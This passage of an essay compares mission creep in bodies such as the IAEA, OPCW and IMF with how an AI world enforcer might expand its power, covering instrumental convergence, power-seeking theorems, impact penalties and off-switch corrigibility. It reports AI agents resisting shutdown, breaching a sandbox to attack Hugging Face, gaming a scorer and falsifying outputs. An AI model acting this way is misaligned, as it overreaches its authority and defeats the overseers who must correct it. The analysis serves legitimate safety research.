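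Real states have also had rivals. People and businesses could move abroad, lenders could refuse to lend, and citizens of a badly governed country could see that neighbouring countries were doing better. Within a singleton's territory, people could still move between countries, which would restrain national governments but not the enforcer. Elections and courts could remain, but if the enforcer ignored them, no outside power could step in.

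An expiry date does not by itself stop an emergency power from becoming permanent. Britain introduced an income tax in 1799 to pay for war with France, abolished it after the war, and brought it back in 1842 as a temporary measure. The tax still expires by law every April, and Parliament renews it every year. Parliament could refuse, as it did in 1816, because the tax collectors depend on Parliament and not the other way round. An enforcer's emergency powers would need renewal by a body that could refuse and make the enforcer comply.

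## What happened to institutions with narrow mandates

National governments grew mostly by providing services that a minimal enforcer would leave to others. International bodies founded for one purpose are a closer comparison, and some of them inspect weapons or make rules for states. Critics often accuse these bodies of mission creep, but they use the phrase for four different changes:

- Members give the institution a new task.
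- The institution reinterprets the mandate it already has.
- Officials put its tools to new uses.
- The institution fails at its original task. This isn't expansion, but it often leads to expansion, because the usual remedy is more power.

The founders of a minimal singleton should worry most about the enforcer reinterpreting its mandate or putting old tools to new uses, because it can do both without anyone else's agreement.

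| Institution | Founding mandate | What changed | Cause | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Promote nuclear energy and check that it stays peaceful | Inspectors may look for undeclared work | They had missed Iraq's weapons programme | Its Board; each state chooses whether to accept |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Verify the destruction of chemical weapons and investigate alleged use | It may name the attackers | Russia blocked the previous investigation | Member states, by 82 votes to 24 |
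| UN Security Council | Respond to threats to international peace | It makes general rules for all states | The attacks of 11 September 2001 | Its own 15 members |
| International Monetary Fund | Help countries with balance-of-payments problems | Loan conditions cover much more of the economy | Political pressure and new economic ideas | Its Board, and borrowers who needed the money |
| British surveillance law | Regulate covert surveillance, mainly defended as a tool against serious threats | Councils used it against minor offences | Broad wording and many authorised users | Parliament, then council officials case by case |

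### Inspectors who missed a weapons programme

Under the agreements that most states signed after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked the nuclear material that governments had declared, so they could account for all of it and still miss a secret weapons programme. In 1991 they discovered that Iraq had been running one alongside its declared nuclear programme. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* reports that some of the work had gone on in buildings next to the ones they were inspecting. It finds some fault with how the agency did its job but more with the safeguards system itself.

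The agency began to use legal powers it had rarely exercised, and it sought new ones. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* describes a five-year effort to rethink the system, which led to agreement on a new model text in 1997. States that accept it must provide more information and, as the IAEA Bulletin (1999) explains, give inspectors access to more places. But Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* notes that acceptance is voluntary, so a government that is hiding something can decline.

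The agency was still looking for the same violation, and the alternative was to keep inspecting only what Iraq chose to show it, so it would be odd to call this mission creep. Even so, surveillance grew considerably without any new prohibition. Mayhew (2023) describes the Protocol as a reactive step and finds that much of the change in nuclear safeguards has followed the same pattern. If a single missed breach might be fatal, a world enforcer could not wait for a failure. It would have to ask for new powers in advance, when the evidence that it needed them was much weaker.

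### Naming the attackers

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose general purpose criterion bans any toxic chemical meant as a weapon. During the Syrian civil war, its inspectors could report that sarin or chlorine had been used, but not who had used it. A joint investigation with the United Nations identified those responsible from 2015 until Russia vetoed its renewal in late 2017.

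Al-Bab's *Syria chemical attacks* (2018) describes how other countries then looked for another way to continue. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that Britain and 11 other countries requested a special session of the members. In June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, to let the OPCW identify those responsible, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute. The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast and got 77%, though the 82 countries in favor were only about 42% of the membership. A single vote against would have blocked a formal amendment to the convention, so an ordinary decision was the only realistic route.

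Syria's ambassador, Al-Sabbagh (2018), objected in *Explanation of Vote* that the decision was political and had no legal basis in the convention. The text of the decision, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), begins by recalling the convention's aim of completely excluding the use of chemical weapons. The supporters seem to have the better argument about purpose, since it is hard to enforce a ban on using a weapon without finding out who used it. Syria had a fair point about procedure, because a majority had enlarged the mandate over the objections of the state it most wanted to investigate.

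The new power also exposed an earlier failure in the OPCW's original task, which was to verify the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons. In 2020 the investigators concluded that Syria had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council inferred that Syria had never declared and destroyed its whole stockpile, as HSToday reports.

Founders of a minimal enforcer might want to separate detecting breaches from assigning blame, so that the same officials do not act as both police and judges. The Syrian case suggests this separation would be hard to maintain if the body that assigned blame stopped working.

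### General laws from the Security Council

The UN Charter lets the Security Council decide for itself what counts as a threat to international peace. Marschik (2005) explains in *The Security Council as World Legislator?* that during the 1990s the Council took on territorial administration, war crimes tribunals, borders and compensation claims. Until 2001, it tied each of these to a particular conflict.

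Resolution 1373, which the Council passed 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, had no such limit. It required every state to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. Resolution 1540, in 2004, required every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. *Interpretation of legislative Security Council resolutions* (2008) argues that both are legislation, because the duties they impose are general and have no limit in space or time. *The Security Council as World Legislature* (Talmon, 2005) quotes Costa Rica's representative as saying that the Council had, for the first time in history, legislated for the rest of the international community. All 15 Council members voted for both resolutions, while the more than 170 other UN members had no vote.

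Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, denies that the Council has acquired legislative powers or is the legislature of a world government. That is a reasonable legal position, but governments still had to change their laws, whether or not the resolutions counted as legislation.

States' resistance faded, and Musmeci (2023) finds that they welcomed and widely sponsored later general resolutions about foreign terrorist fighters. They may have decided that the earlier rules worked, or just got used to them. An enforcer's overseers could likewise mistake states' familiarity with its rules for approval.

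Of the five cases, the Security Council most resembles a minimal singleton. Resolution 1540 deals with a danger that one would exist to prevent, and the Council decides when its own powers apply. However, any of the five permanent members can veto a new rule, and the Council depends on national governments to enforce its rules.

### The IMF's widening conditions

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that are running out of foreign currency, on condition that they change their policies. *IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014* (Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King, 2016) reports that for the IMF's first four decades, those conditions were mostly about budget deficits, monetary policy and exchange rates. A government had to reduce its deficit, but it could choose which taxes to raise or which spending to cut. In the 1980s the IMF also began to demand structural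 reforms, such as privatising state companies and removing trade barriers. Later it added conditions on labour markets, social policy and the quality of government.

Kentikelenis and colleagues found 55,465 conditions in IMF loans to 131 countries between 1985 and 2014. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (2008) counted an average of 17 structural conditions per programme per year between 1995 and 2004, and borrowers met only about half of them on time. The office found that about two-thirds were in core areas such as taxation and banking. The IMF had therefore added to its original work without abandoning it. During the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, its list of demands for Indonesia reached 140 items at one point, including an end to price controls on cement and the removal of protections for dairy farmers. The economist Morris Goldstein, who had worked at the IMF for 25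 years, called the scope and depth of its conditions excessive in an article that Global Policy Forum reposted.

Outside criticism had an effect. A commission quoted in Goldstein's *IMF Structural Programs* reported in 2000 that detailed conditions had made the programmes unwieldy and often ineffectual. The IMF began to cut back its conditions that year, and in 2002 it adopted guidelines that allowed only those critical to a programme's goals. These guidelines were its third set, after those of 1968 and 1979 (IMF, *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality*, 2025). An IMF review cited in *The lender that governs*, an opinion piece in the newspaper Dawn, found only about 10 structural conditions per programme per year between 2008 and 2010. But Kentikelenis and colleagues report that the number of conditions and the range of policies they covered both rose sharply in 2014.

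The IMF also reviews the economic policies of all its members, including those that don't borrow. *The Evolving Application of the IMF's Mandate* (2024), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, describes how these reviews expanded into governance, social spending, digital money, climate change and gender, although the legal mandate had not changed since 1978. In 2012 the IMF's Executive Board adopted a test that allows staff to examine any policy that could significantly affect a country's stability, which could include nearly everything a government does.

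The IMF's Managing Director initiated all five expansions. The evaluators found that one reason was the Managing Director's regular policy agenda, which came out so often that it needed new topics to avoid repetition. The Board held 28 meetings on the five strategies, yet many of its members said it was hard to change course once the process had begun. At the time of the evaluation, the IMF had not dropped any of the newer areas. According to the evaluators' history of the mandate, the IMF's budget stayed almost the same in real terms from 2003 to 2023, so anyone who judged its scope by its spending would have missed the change.

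The evaluators nevertheless found the expansion lawful and broadly in line with what members wanted. The officials relied on a test that the members had accepted and that excluded very little, so they were not defying the members.

### Surveillance powers and school places

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 set rules for phone tapping, informers and covert surveillance. Its defenders mostly cited terrorism and serious crime, but the Act also let local councils authorise some kinds of surveillance, and councils used it to investigate littering and dog fouling. In 2008 officials in Poole secretly watched a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in the catchment area of a popular school. A tribunal later ruled the surveillance unlawful.

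RIPA is a less clear example of mission creep than its reputation suggests. The Act allowed surveillance to prevent or detect crime in general, so councils often did not have to stretch its wording. The larger gap was between the threats politicians cited to justify the powers and the purposes Parliament wrote into the Act. Parliament narrowed that gap in 2012. Councils now need a magistrate's approval and can generally use covert surveillance only for offences punishable by at least six months in prison.

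In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) defines function creep as a change in a data-processing system's proper activity that transforms the system but is hard to notice as it happens. Each new use looks like a small extension of the previous one, so nobody debates the whole change. Koops links this to ratchet effects, in which a change is much easier to make than to undo. The AI Now Institute goes further and argues that function creep is normal for algorithmic systems because people can easily repurpose them.

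That seems right about the technology but too pessimistic about legal limits on its use. A world enforcer's cameras could catch shoplifters as easily as bomb-makers, and officials would be constantly tempted to use them that way. But a law could forbid officials to search the recordings for anything except a short list of breaches, and forbid courts to accept evidence of anything else. The British reforms suggest that such limits are possible when a legislature can impose them on the people who operate the system.

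### Bodies that stayed narrow

Some international bodies have stayed close to their original field. The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, still sets rules for exchanging mail between countries. It has also taken up postal banking and online shopping, both closely connected to the work of post offices. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures, founded in 1875 to look after the metre and the kilogram, still works on measurement. Its members amended their treaty in 1921 to add electrical units.

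Weakness does not keep an organisation narrow, though it does make expansion less dangerous. Neither body can force a government to do much, but neither can UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural organisation, and it still moved into bioethics. *Expert knowledge as a strategic resource* explains that UNESCO had no relevant expertise and that the subject was closer to other organisations' mandates, but its officials got around this by recruiting outside experts. The article adds that such a strategy can succeed if states are not deadlocked.

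Dependence on members' money is not enough either, since UNESCO depends on it too. But it does give members a way to object. In 2018 the United States announced it would leave the Postal Union over the low rates foreign post offices paid to have their parcels delivered in America. The members changed the rules the following year, and the United States stayed.

A well-defined technical subject is probably more important. Whether a proposal concerns measurement or the post is fairly easy to tell, but it is much harder to say what is irrelevant to economic stability, as the IMF's test requires. A compute limit is closer to the definition of the kilogram in this respect, while a ban on anything "comparably dangerous" is closer to the IMF's test. However, precision is harder for an enforcer to maintain, because people try to design around prohibitions in a way they don't with the definition of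 the kilogram.

### Explanations for expansion

Political scientists often analyse these bodies using principal-agent theory. States (the principals) delegate work to an organisation (their agent), whose officials may have different aims and better information. The states can monitor the officials, cut their budget or replace their leaders, but each of these takes effort and agreement. The theory fits the IMF well. Most members of its Executive Board thought the Managing Director largely drove the choices about new areas of work because the Board lacked a consensus.

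Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, object that applying this theory requires knowing in advance what the officials want. They argue that officials' aims come partly from the culture of the bureaucracy, and that the bureaucracy's power comes from its rules and expertise as well as from the states that created it. For example, an organisation without an army can affect people's lives by defining who counts as a "refugee".

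They describe five ways in which bureaucratic culture can make an organisation defeat its own stated mission:

- Procedures become ends in themselves. UN officials have held elections in troubled countries even when there was evidence that an election was premature.
- Officials apply general rules where local conditions differ. Critics say the IMF did this in the Asian crisis, when it prescribed much the same austerity as it had in Latin America.
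- Exceptions to safety rules gradually become routine, as they did at NASA before the Challenger space shuttle disaster.
- Officials become insulated from outside evidence about their performance.
- Different parts of the organisation develop conflicting cultures.

These mainly explain why institutions fail, and growth is only sometimes a result. But a vague mission, weak feedback and strong professional cultures can make the problems worse, and a world enforcer would almost certainly have weak feedback. If a year passed without a catastrophe, its officials could not easily tell whether they had prevented one or nobody had tried. They might measure success by inspections or arrests, which they could always increase.

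*The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu, 2026) is the broadest quantitative test of why international organisations expand. It uses 630,500 job postings from 234 organisations between 2007 and 2024, and assumes that new jobs show what an organisation does even if its treaty stays the same. Liu used a language model to sort the postings by subject, then compared organisations before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The control group was 24 organisations whose work had little to do with AI, such as an African bureau for animal resources.

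Liu finds that organisations moved into AI only if their largest member economy had begun to discuss it more in UN speeches. In those organisations, the share of work on AI and telecommunications rose by about 23.7 percentage points. This effect is surprisingly large, and much of it may not be work on governing AI because the figure combines the two subjects, so its direction is more informative than its size. Liu also finds that organisations dominated by the United States reduced their focus on climate after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, so expansion is sometimes reversible.

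Interviews with 14 officials suggest a motive. Two former senior IMF officials told Liu that when there was no financial crisis, the leadership had to "look for other things to do" to stay relevant. A successful world enforcer could face the same problem for decades. If it depended on one powerful state for money, its officials would probably look for work that state valued. If nobody controlled its budget, they would have less need to please anyone, but also less reason to stop when a government objected.

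### How far the comparison holds

The five cases above are well known because the institutions changed, so they can't show how often narrow bodies expand. The legal scholar Sinclair also studied organisations that gained powers without formally amending their treaties. Sinclair's cases are good evidence that treaties can fail to limit an institution, but not that they usually do.

Liu's sample is much larger but has its own bias. It leaves out many bodies with only a handful of employees, and these may be the most likely to stay narrow. Job postings can also make a broad founding mandate look like drift. For example, about 40% of the IAEA's work falls outside energy, in subjects such as health and farming, but its founders explicitly wanted atomic energy to contribute to health and prosperity.

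Some of the changes also helped the institutions do what they were founded to do, most clearly the search for undeclared nuclear sites, but also the naming of those who used chemical weapons. An enforcer whose methods never changed would probably become useless as people learned to evade them. Its founders should therefore judge an expansion by whether it adds new purposes or new powers over people who pose no danger.

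The biggest difference from a minimal singleton is that none of these institutions was supreme. The IAEA could not make states accept its Protocol, and Russia could end an investigation with a veto. Governments that disliked the IMF's conditions could refuse its loans, although that was often very costly. These bodies therefore expanded mostly where powerful states wanted them to, or at least did not object strongly.

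A supreme enforcer would have less need to compete for money and attention, which might remove one common motive for expansion. But it could ignore the kinds of pressure that reversed some of the changes. The IMF reduced its conditions after criticism from governments and outside experts, and British councils lost powers because Parliament could change the law. On balance, supremacy would probably make expansion more dangerous, because an enforcer might have other motives to expand and nobody else could force it to give up powers.

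## Why an AI enforcer might extend its own power

Some international bodies expanded because their officials wanted to stay relevant or to please a powerful member. An AI enforcer might care about neither, and Bostrom does not expect every singleton to expand as bureaucracies do. Goertzel, who proposed the AI Nanny, argues that "absolute power corrupts absolutely" is a fact about human psychology, not about intelligent systems in general. In his view, an AI built to pursue certain goals would have no reason to become greedy or selfish later.

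Goertzel is probably right about greed, but an AI that isn't greedy could still seek more power if that would help it do its task.

### The argument from instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that even AI systems with harmless goals could be harmful unless people designed them carefully. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An advanced AI has a goal and chooses the actions it expects to achieve that goal best.
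2. It can do little for its goal once someone has destroyed it or switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent this.
3. If someone changed its goal, it would stop working towards the present one, so it has a reason to prevent that too.
4. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources help with almost any goal, so it has a reason to acquire them.
5. Unless its designers counteract these tendencies, an AI will therefore seek safety and resources whatever its goal is.

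In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. To play more chess, it would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns without any drive to do so, because not filing would get in the way of other things they want. An enforcer could likewise gather power without anything like ambition.

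Goertzel replied that Omohundro's argument is mainly evolutionary and applies to an AI competing for survival with others about as strong, whereas the Nanny would have no equals. Omohundro does say that competition pushes agents towards rational behaviour, but he adds that a self-improving AI would look for every possible weakness in itself, not just those a competitor is exploiting now. The reasons in steps 2 to 4 also don't depend on having rivals.

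Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with no competitors could still use extra resources for backup systems, stronger defences and computers to work out better plans. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it might colonise space, because self-copying probes would let it gain more resources with very little extra effort.

Having no rivals removes some reasons to expand, such as arms races. Bostrom also lists reasons why a singleton might not develop a technology. It may have no use for the technology, find it too expensive, have goals that forbid it, or have promised not to develop it, or rebels might use it. The last reason is not very reassuring, since an enforcer that avoids whatever might help rebels is protecting its own position.

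### How the wording of the goal changes the choice

Suppose an enforcer's only goal is to minimise the chance that anyone ever builds a forbidden AI. With its present powers, the chance is 1 in 10,000, but monitoring every private computer would lower it to 1 in 100,000. The enforcer would start monitoring, because its goal gives no weight to privacy. Another power might then cut the chance to 1 in a million. Because the chance never reaches zero, the enforcer would always have a reason to seek more power.

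A penalty for harm makes the enforcer weigh each new power against the harm it does. Monitoring every computer reduces the risk of a forbidden AI from 0.0001 to 0.00001. If such an AI would kill all eight billion people, the monitoring saves 720,000 lives on average, so the enforcer would hold back only if its designers had rated the loss of privacy as worse than 720,000 deaths. The next power would save only 72,000 lives, so the penalty should eventually stop the expansion.

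But a penalty term covers only the harms designers thought to include. If they penalize cameras but not propaganda, the enforcer has a reason to use propaganda. Designers also have to decide whose lives count. If they count a thousand times as many people by including future generations, the benefit of monitoring rises to 720 million lives, and very few harms would outweigh it.

A cut-off sets the level of risk the enforcer can accept. If the cut-off is 1 in 5,000, the enforcer has already met it and doesn't need to monitor anyone's computer. But Bostrom points out that an AI told to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on checking its count forever, and gathering resources for more checks, if its goal included no penalty for doing so. The enforcer can't be certain of its risk estimate either, so it might expand surveillance just to confirm that it had met the cut-off. A cut-off also doesn't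 rule out extreme methods. Total control of the world would meet it too, and the enforcer has no reason to prefer a milder plan unless its goal also penalizes drastic ones. The founders would also have to specify what period the cut-off covers, because a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year adds up to almost 10% over a thousand years.

A side constraint, such as "never monitor private computers", applies no matter how large the benefit of breaking it would be. The enforcer would accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 and look for other ways to lower that risk, which might include a loophole. Omohundro imagines giving an AI a revulsion against changing its own code, and expects that it would build a second AI to do the work instead. An enforcer could similarly buy its data from a company that monitors private computers. If the designers forbade it to make monitoring by anyone more likely, it might be unable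 to act at all, since almost anything it did could have that effect.

Founders would do best to combine the three. Side constraints could protect the most important liberties, while the cut-off and the cost term would discourage expansion in areas nobody thought to constrain.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The example depends on one particular goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove something about goals in general. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a score. They define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

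POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. E means the average over reward functions, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a shutdown state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

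The main result comes from counting how often shutdown is an agent's best option. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in one of three other states. Of all the ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, a quarter give shutdown the highest reward. In the other three quarters, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will stay on. With 999 other states, shutdown would be best in only one assignment in 1,000.

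Turner and colleagues prove a more general version. If the long-run outcomes available after one choice include a copy of those available after another, the first choice is at least as good for most shuffles of any reward function. In their example, the video game *Pac-Man*, most reward functions favour keeping the player alive, even though most are unrelated to the game's usual score.

The theorems apply only when the agent follows an optimal policy and knows which state it is in, and when the environment has the right symmetries. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman AI systems are rarely optimal at complicated tasks. They only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, and say that nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking would disempower others.

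*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption of optimality and extends the results to many other ways of making decisions. These include settling for an option that is good enough, so the argument still applies to an AI with a cut-off. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds the condition that the theory applies to trained AI systems insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on. Turner has since agreed with a critic that it was a mistake to think in terms of optimal policies at all, though he still finds the theorems interesting.

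### The critics

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate: that power is useful for many goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. For example, Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He thinks the theorems support some tendency to keep options open and avoid shutdown, but that this falls far short of world domination.

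He also doubts that we can learn much from counting reward functions. Suppose designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. By the same counting argument, most reward functions would now favour Dreamland, so designers would have an easy fix. If a clever agent would instead notice that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad adds that designers do not choose goals at random, so it matters little what most possible goals would favour.

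In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's goals are random, and still finds much less convergence than Bostrom does. An AI that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by developing advanced technology first. Gallow finds that an AI with random goals would be biased towards only three kinds of choice: those that leave less to chance, those that preserve its present desires, and those that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources.

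These three biases may be weak, but they would be worrying in an enforcer. An agent that wants to preserve its desires has a reason to resist correction, and one that wants to leave less to chance has a reason to control people who might do something unexpected.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the original thesis. He proves that power is useful for most goals in several precise senses, but also that which of two options gives an agent more power sometimes depends on its goals. For example, controlling every port would suit different goals than controlling every bank. The thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If one option would let an agent bring about any outcome it liked, that option is at least as good as the others for every goal. A world enforcer might constantly face such a choice,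 which most AI systems never will.

### What remains for a narrow preventive goal

The objections to the theorems do little to weaken the worry about an enforcer, because its designers will have tried to give it a particular goal, and predicting what it would do doesn't require averaging over random ones. Its goal also gives it more reason to seek power than most goals would. Preventing something from ever happening is a task that never ends, unlike delivering milk. People are the source of the risk, so control over them is directly useful. And if someone switches the enforcer off, the danger it was holding back returns.

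The argument still assumes that the AI cares about little besides prevention. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. An enforcer built from a language model might likewise respect privacy and liberty even if its objective included no penalty for violating them.

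That possibility deserves more weight now than when Omohundro and Bostrom were writing, since they mostly imagined AI systems with simple goals that programmers had written. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what it would do during a difficult task. Thorstad himself notes that an AI could understand that something is wrong without being motivated to avoid it.

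### Limits on impact

Some remedies penalise an AI for changing the world too much. In a method called attainable utility preservation, which Turner helped to develop, the AI has a set of extra goals that it does not pursue. Before acting, it estimates how well it could achieve each of these goals after the action and how well it could if it did nothing. The penalty is proportional to the average difference. Gaining a power that is useful for many purposes therefore brings a large penalty, even if the designers never listed that power.

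In the worked example, suppose that monitoring every computer would change the enforcer's ability to achieve these extra goals by 0.02 on average. With a weight of 0.01, the penalty is 0.0002. This is more than the 0.00009 reduction in risk, so the enforcer declines the power. With a weight of 0.001, the penalty is only 0.00002, so the enforcer accepts it.

Choosing the penalty's weight would be especially hard for an enforcer, whose job sometimes requires a very large impact. Shutting down a superpower's secret AI project changes the world far more than doing nothing, so a penalty strong enough to prevent expansion might also prevent enforcement. The method may also work badly on an enforcer that can already achieve almost anything, because another surveillance network would add little to its abilities and the penalty would be small. Impact limits would therefore be most useful early, before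 the enforcer has much power.

### Quantilisation

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in 2016 as an alternative to always choosing the best action. The designers start with a distribution of actions they consider fairly safe, such as those careful human officials would take. The AI ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal and picks one at random from, say, the top 1%. Because it rarely picks the most extreme plan, it is less likely to choose a disastrous one that appears to serve the goal perfectly.

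The method guarantees that an AI picking from the top 1% is at most 100 times as likely as the officials to take any given action. If officials would abuse their power in one decision in a million, the AI would do so in at most one in 10,000. But an enforcer makes a great many decisions, and over 10,000 of them, the chance of at least one abuse could be as high as 63%.

An enforcer would also inherit its officials' habits. If they tend to stretch their mandates, as some at the IMF and UNESCO did, some of the highest-ranking actions might do the same. The AI would miss any plan that no official would think of, even if stopping a forbidden project required one. Quantilisation therefore suits routine inspections better than a contest with a superpower.

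### Short time horizons

An AI that cares only about the near future has less reason to build up power. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0 cares only about its next reward, and the tendency to keep options open can disappear. An enforcer that cared only about breaches in the next 24 hours would have no reason to start a surveillance network that took a year to build.

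It would also have no reason to stop a secret project that needed two years to produce a forbidden AI. Designers could address this by forbidding the early steps, such as collecting unregistered chips, so that each step was an immediate breach. People would then have to do the long-term planning, which seems sensible while they can still keep up with those trying to break the rules.

An AI that cares little about the future might still expand its power. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts the future heavily and concludes that it would keep launching space probes, because it discounts the cost of each later launch as much as the benefit. Similarly, an enforcer that looks only one day ahead could gain a great deal of power through small steps that each benefit it within a day.

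### The off switch

If designers cannot get the goal right on the first attempt, they need to be able to correct the AI later. Goertzel wanted his Nanny to stay open to correction, but he conceded it might misunderstand that goal too.

An enforcer has a particularly strong reason to resist being switched off. Suppose the risk of a forbidden AI is 1 in 10,000 while the enforcer is running and 1 in 100 without it. Switching it off would raise the risk by 0.99 percentage points, which is 110 times the reduction in risk from monitoring every private computer.

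One proposal is to make the AI indifferent by giving it a bonus for being switched off that exactly makes up for this loss. It then gains nothing by blocking or pressing the switch. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, found that such an AI also has no reason to keep the switch working. It would design a new version of itself without a switch if doing so saved a little effort.

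Another proposal is to leave the AI uncertain about what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that such an AI can have a reason to let a person switch it off, because the person's decision is evidence that it was about to do something bad. It loses this reason if it becomes certain of its goal or thinks the person makes too many mistakes. An enforcer would often have good grounds to distrust the person at the switch, because people who want to build what it forbids are among those with the most to gain from switching it off.

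This conflict is much more severe for an enforcer than for an ordinary AI assistant. If anyone can switch the enforcer off, a government with a secret project will do so first, and the prohibition will fail. But a mistake in the enforcer's goals may be permanent if nobody can switch it off. Giving the switch to a few trusted people avoids both extremes but makes those people extremely valuable targets. The enforcer would normally guard them against plotters as part of its job, which would give it a reason to watch and control the only people who can correct it.

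A backup could make the conflict milder. If a second enforcer, or a coalition of governments, could take over immediately and hold the risk at 1 in 5,000, switching off the first enforcer would raise the risk by 0.0001 instead of 0.0099. Its incentive to resist would be about 99 times weaker. Founders could also make it easier to suspend a single power than to shut down the whole system. Both arrangements would let overseers correct a mistake without leaving the world unprotected, though neither guarantees that the AI would comply.

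### What current AI agents do

No AI has been in an enforcer's position, but researchers can check whether agents with small, bounded tasks keep to their authority. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported that OpenAI's o3 model prevented its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs in order to finish a set of maths problems. When Palisade instructed the model to allow the shutdown, the number fell to seven. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the behaviour went away when the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority over the task. Confusion about which instruction took priority therefore explains the result better than a wish to survive.

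METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or seem to have completed them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

A much larger incident followed in July, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Errors in the benchmark made some of the tasks impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their task did not authorise this, and METR describes agents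 that recognised this and joined anyway.

The agents seem to have wanted passing scores rather than power for its own sake. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. But they sought information, access to other computers and influence over other agents, much like the means on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. One agent sent about 10% of the work assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to that agent.

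Self-preservation mattered much less. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, describes "sacrificial" agents that deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others. This fits Bostrom's remark that software agents may care less about surviving than about preserving their goals, since copies can carry on the work. An enforcer made of many copies might not resist losing any one of them, so switching off a single copy would be a poor test of whether the system accepts correction.

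Agents also worked on ways to alter the records of their own actions. More than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained false outputs, though all of those they saw were small, easily noticed tests. Greenblatt reports that the agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part.

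The incident is strong evidence that a narrow task does not by itself keep an agent's methods narrow, but weaker evidence about AI agents in general. These agents were doing hacking exercises, so breaking into computers was close to what OpenAI had asked of them. One unreleased model, which OpenAI calls "highly persistent", was responsible for most of the activity, and Greenblatt attributes only about 5% to the other model he names, GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators also had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the enormous transcripts. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information, though METR says the report notes any redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

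Impossible tasks were a major cause of the overreach, and an enforcer could easily have one. If its founders told it to guarantee that nobody ever builds a forbidden AI, it could never fully succeed, so it would always have a reason to try something else. An achievable target would reduce that pressure, but its overseers would still need to notice overreach quickly. OpenAI learned of its agents' breach only a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

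## Holding a single enforcer to account

Noticing that an enforcer has overreached is useful only if somebody can then make it stop. When a national government goes wrong, much of the pressure to stop comes from other countries, but no country would be outside a supreme enforcer's authority.

### What disappears with the last rival

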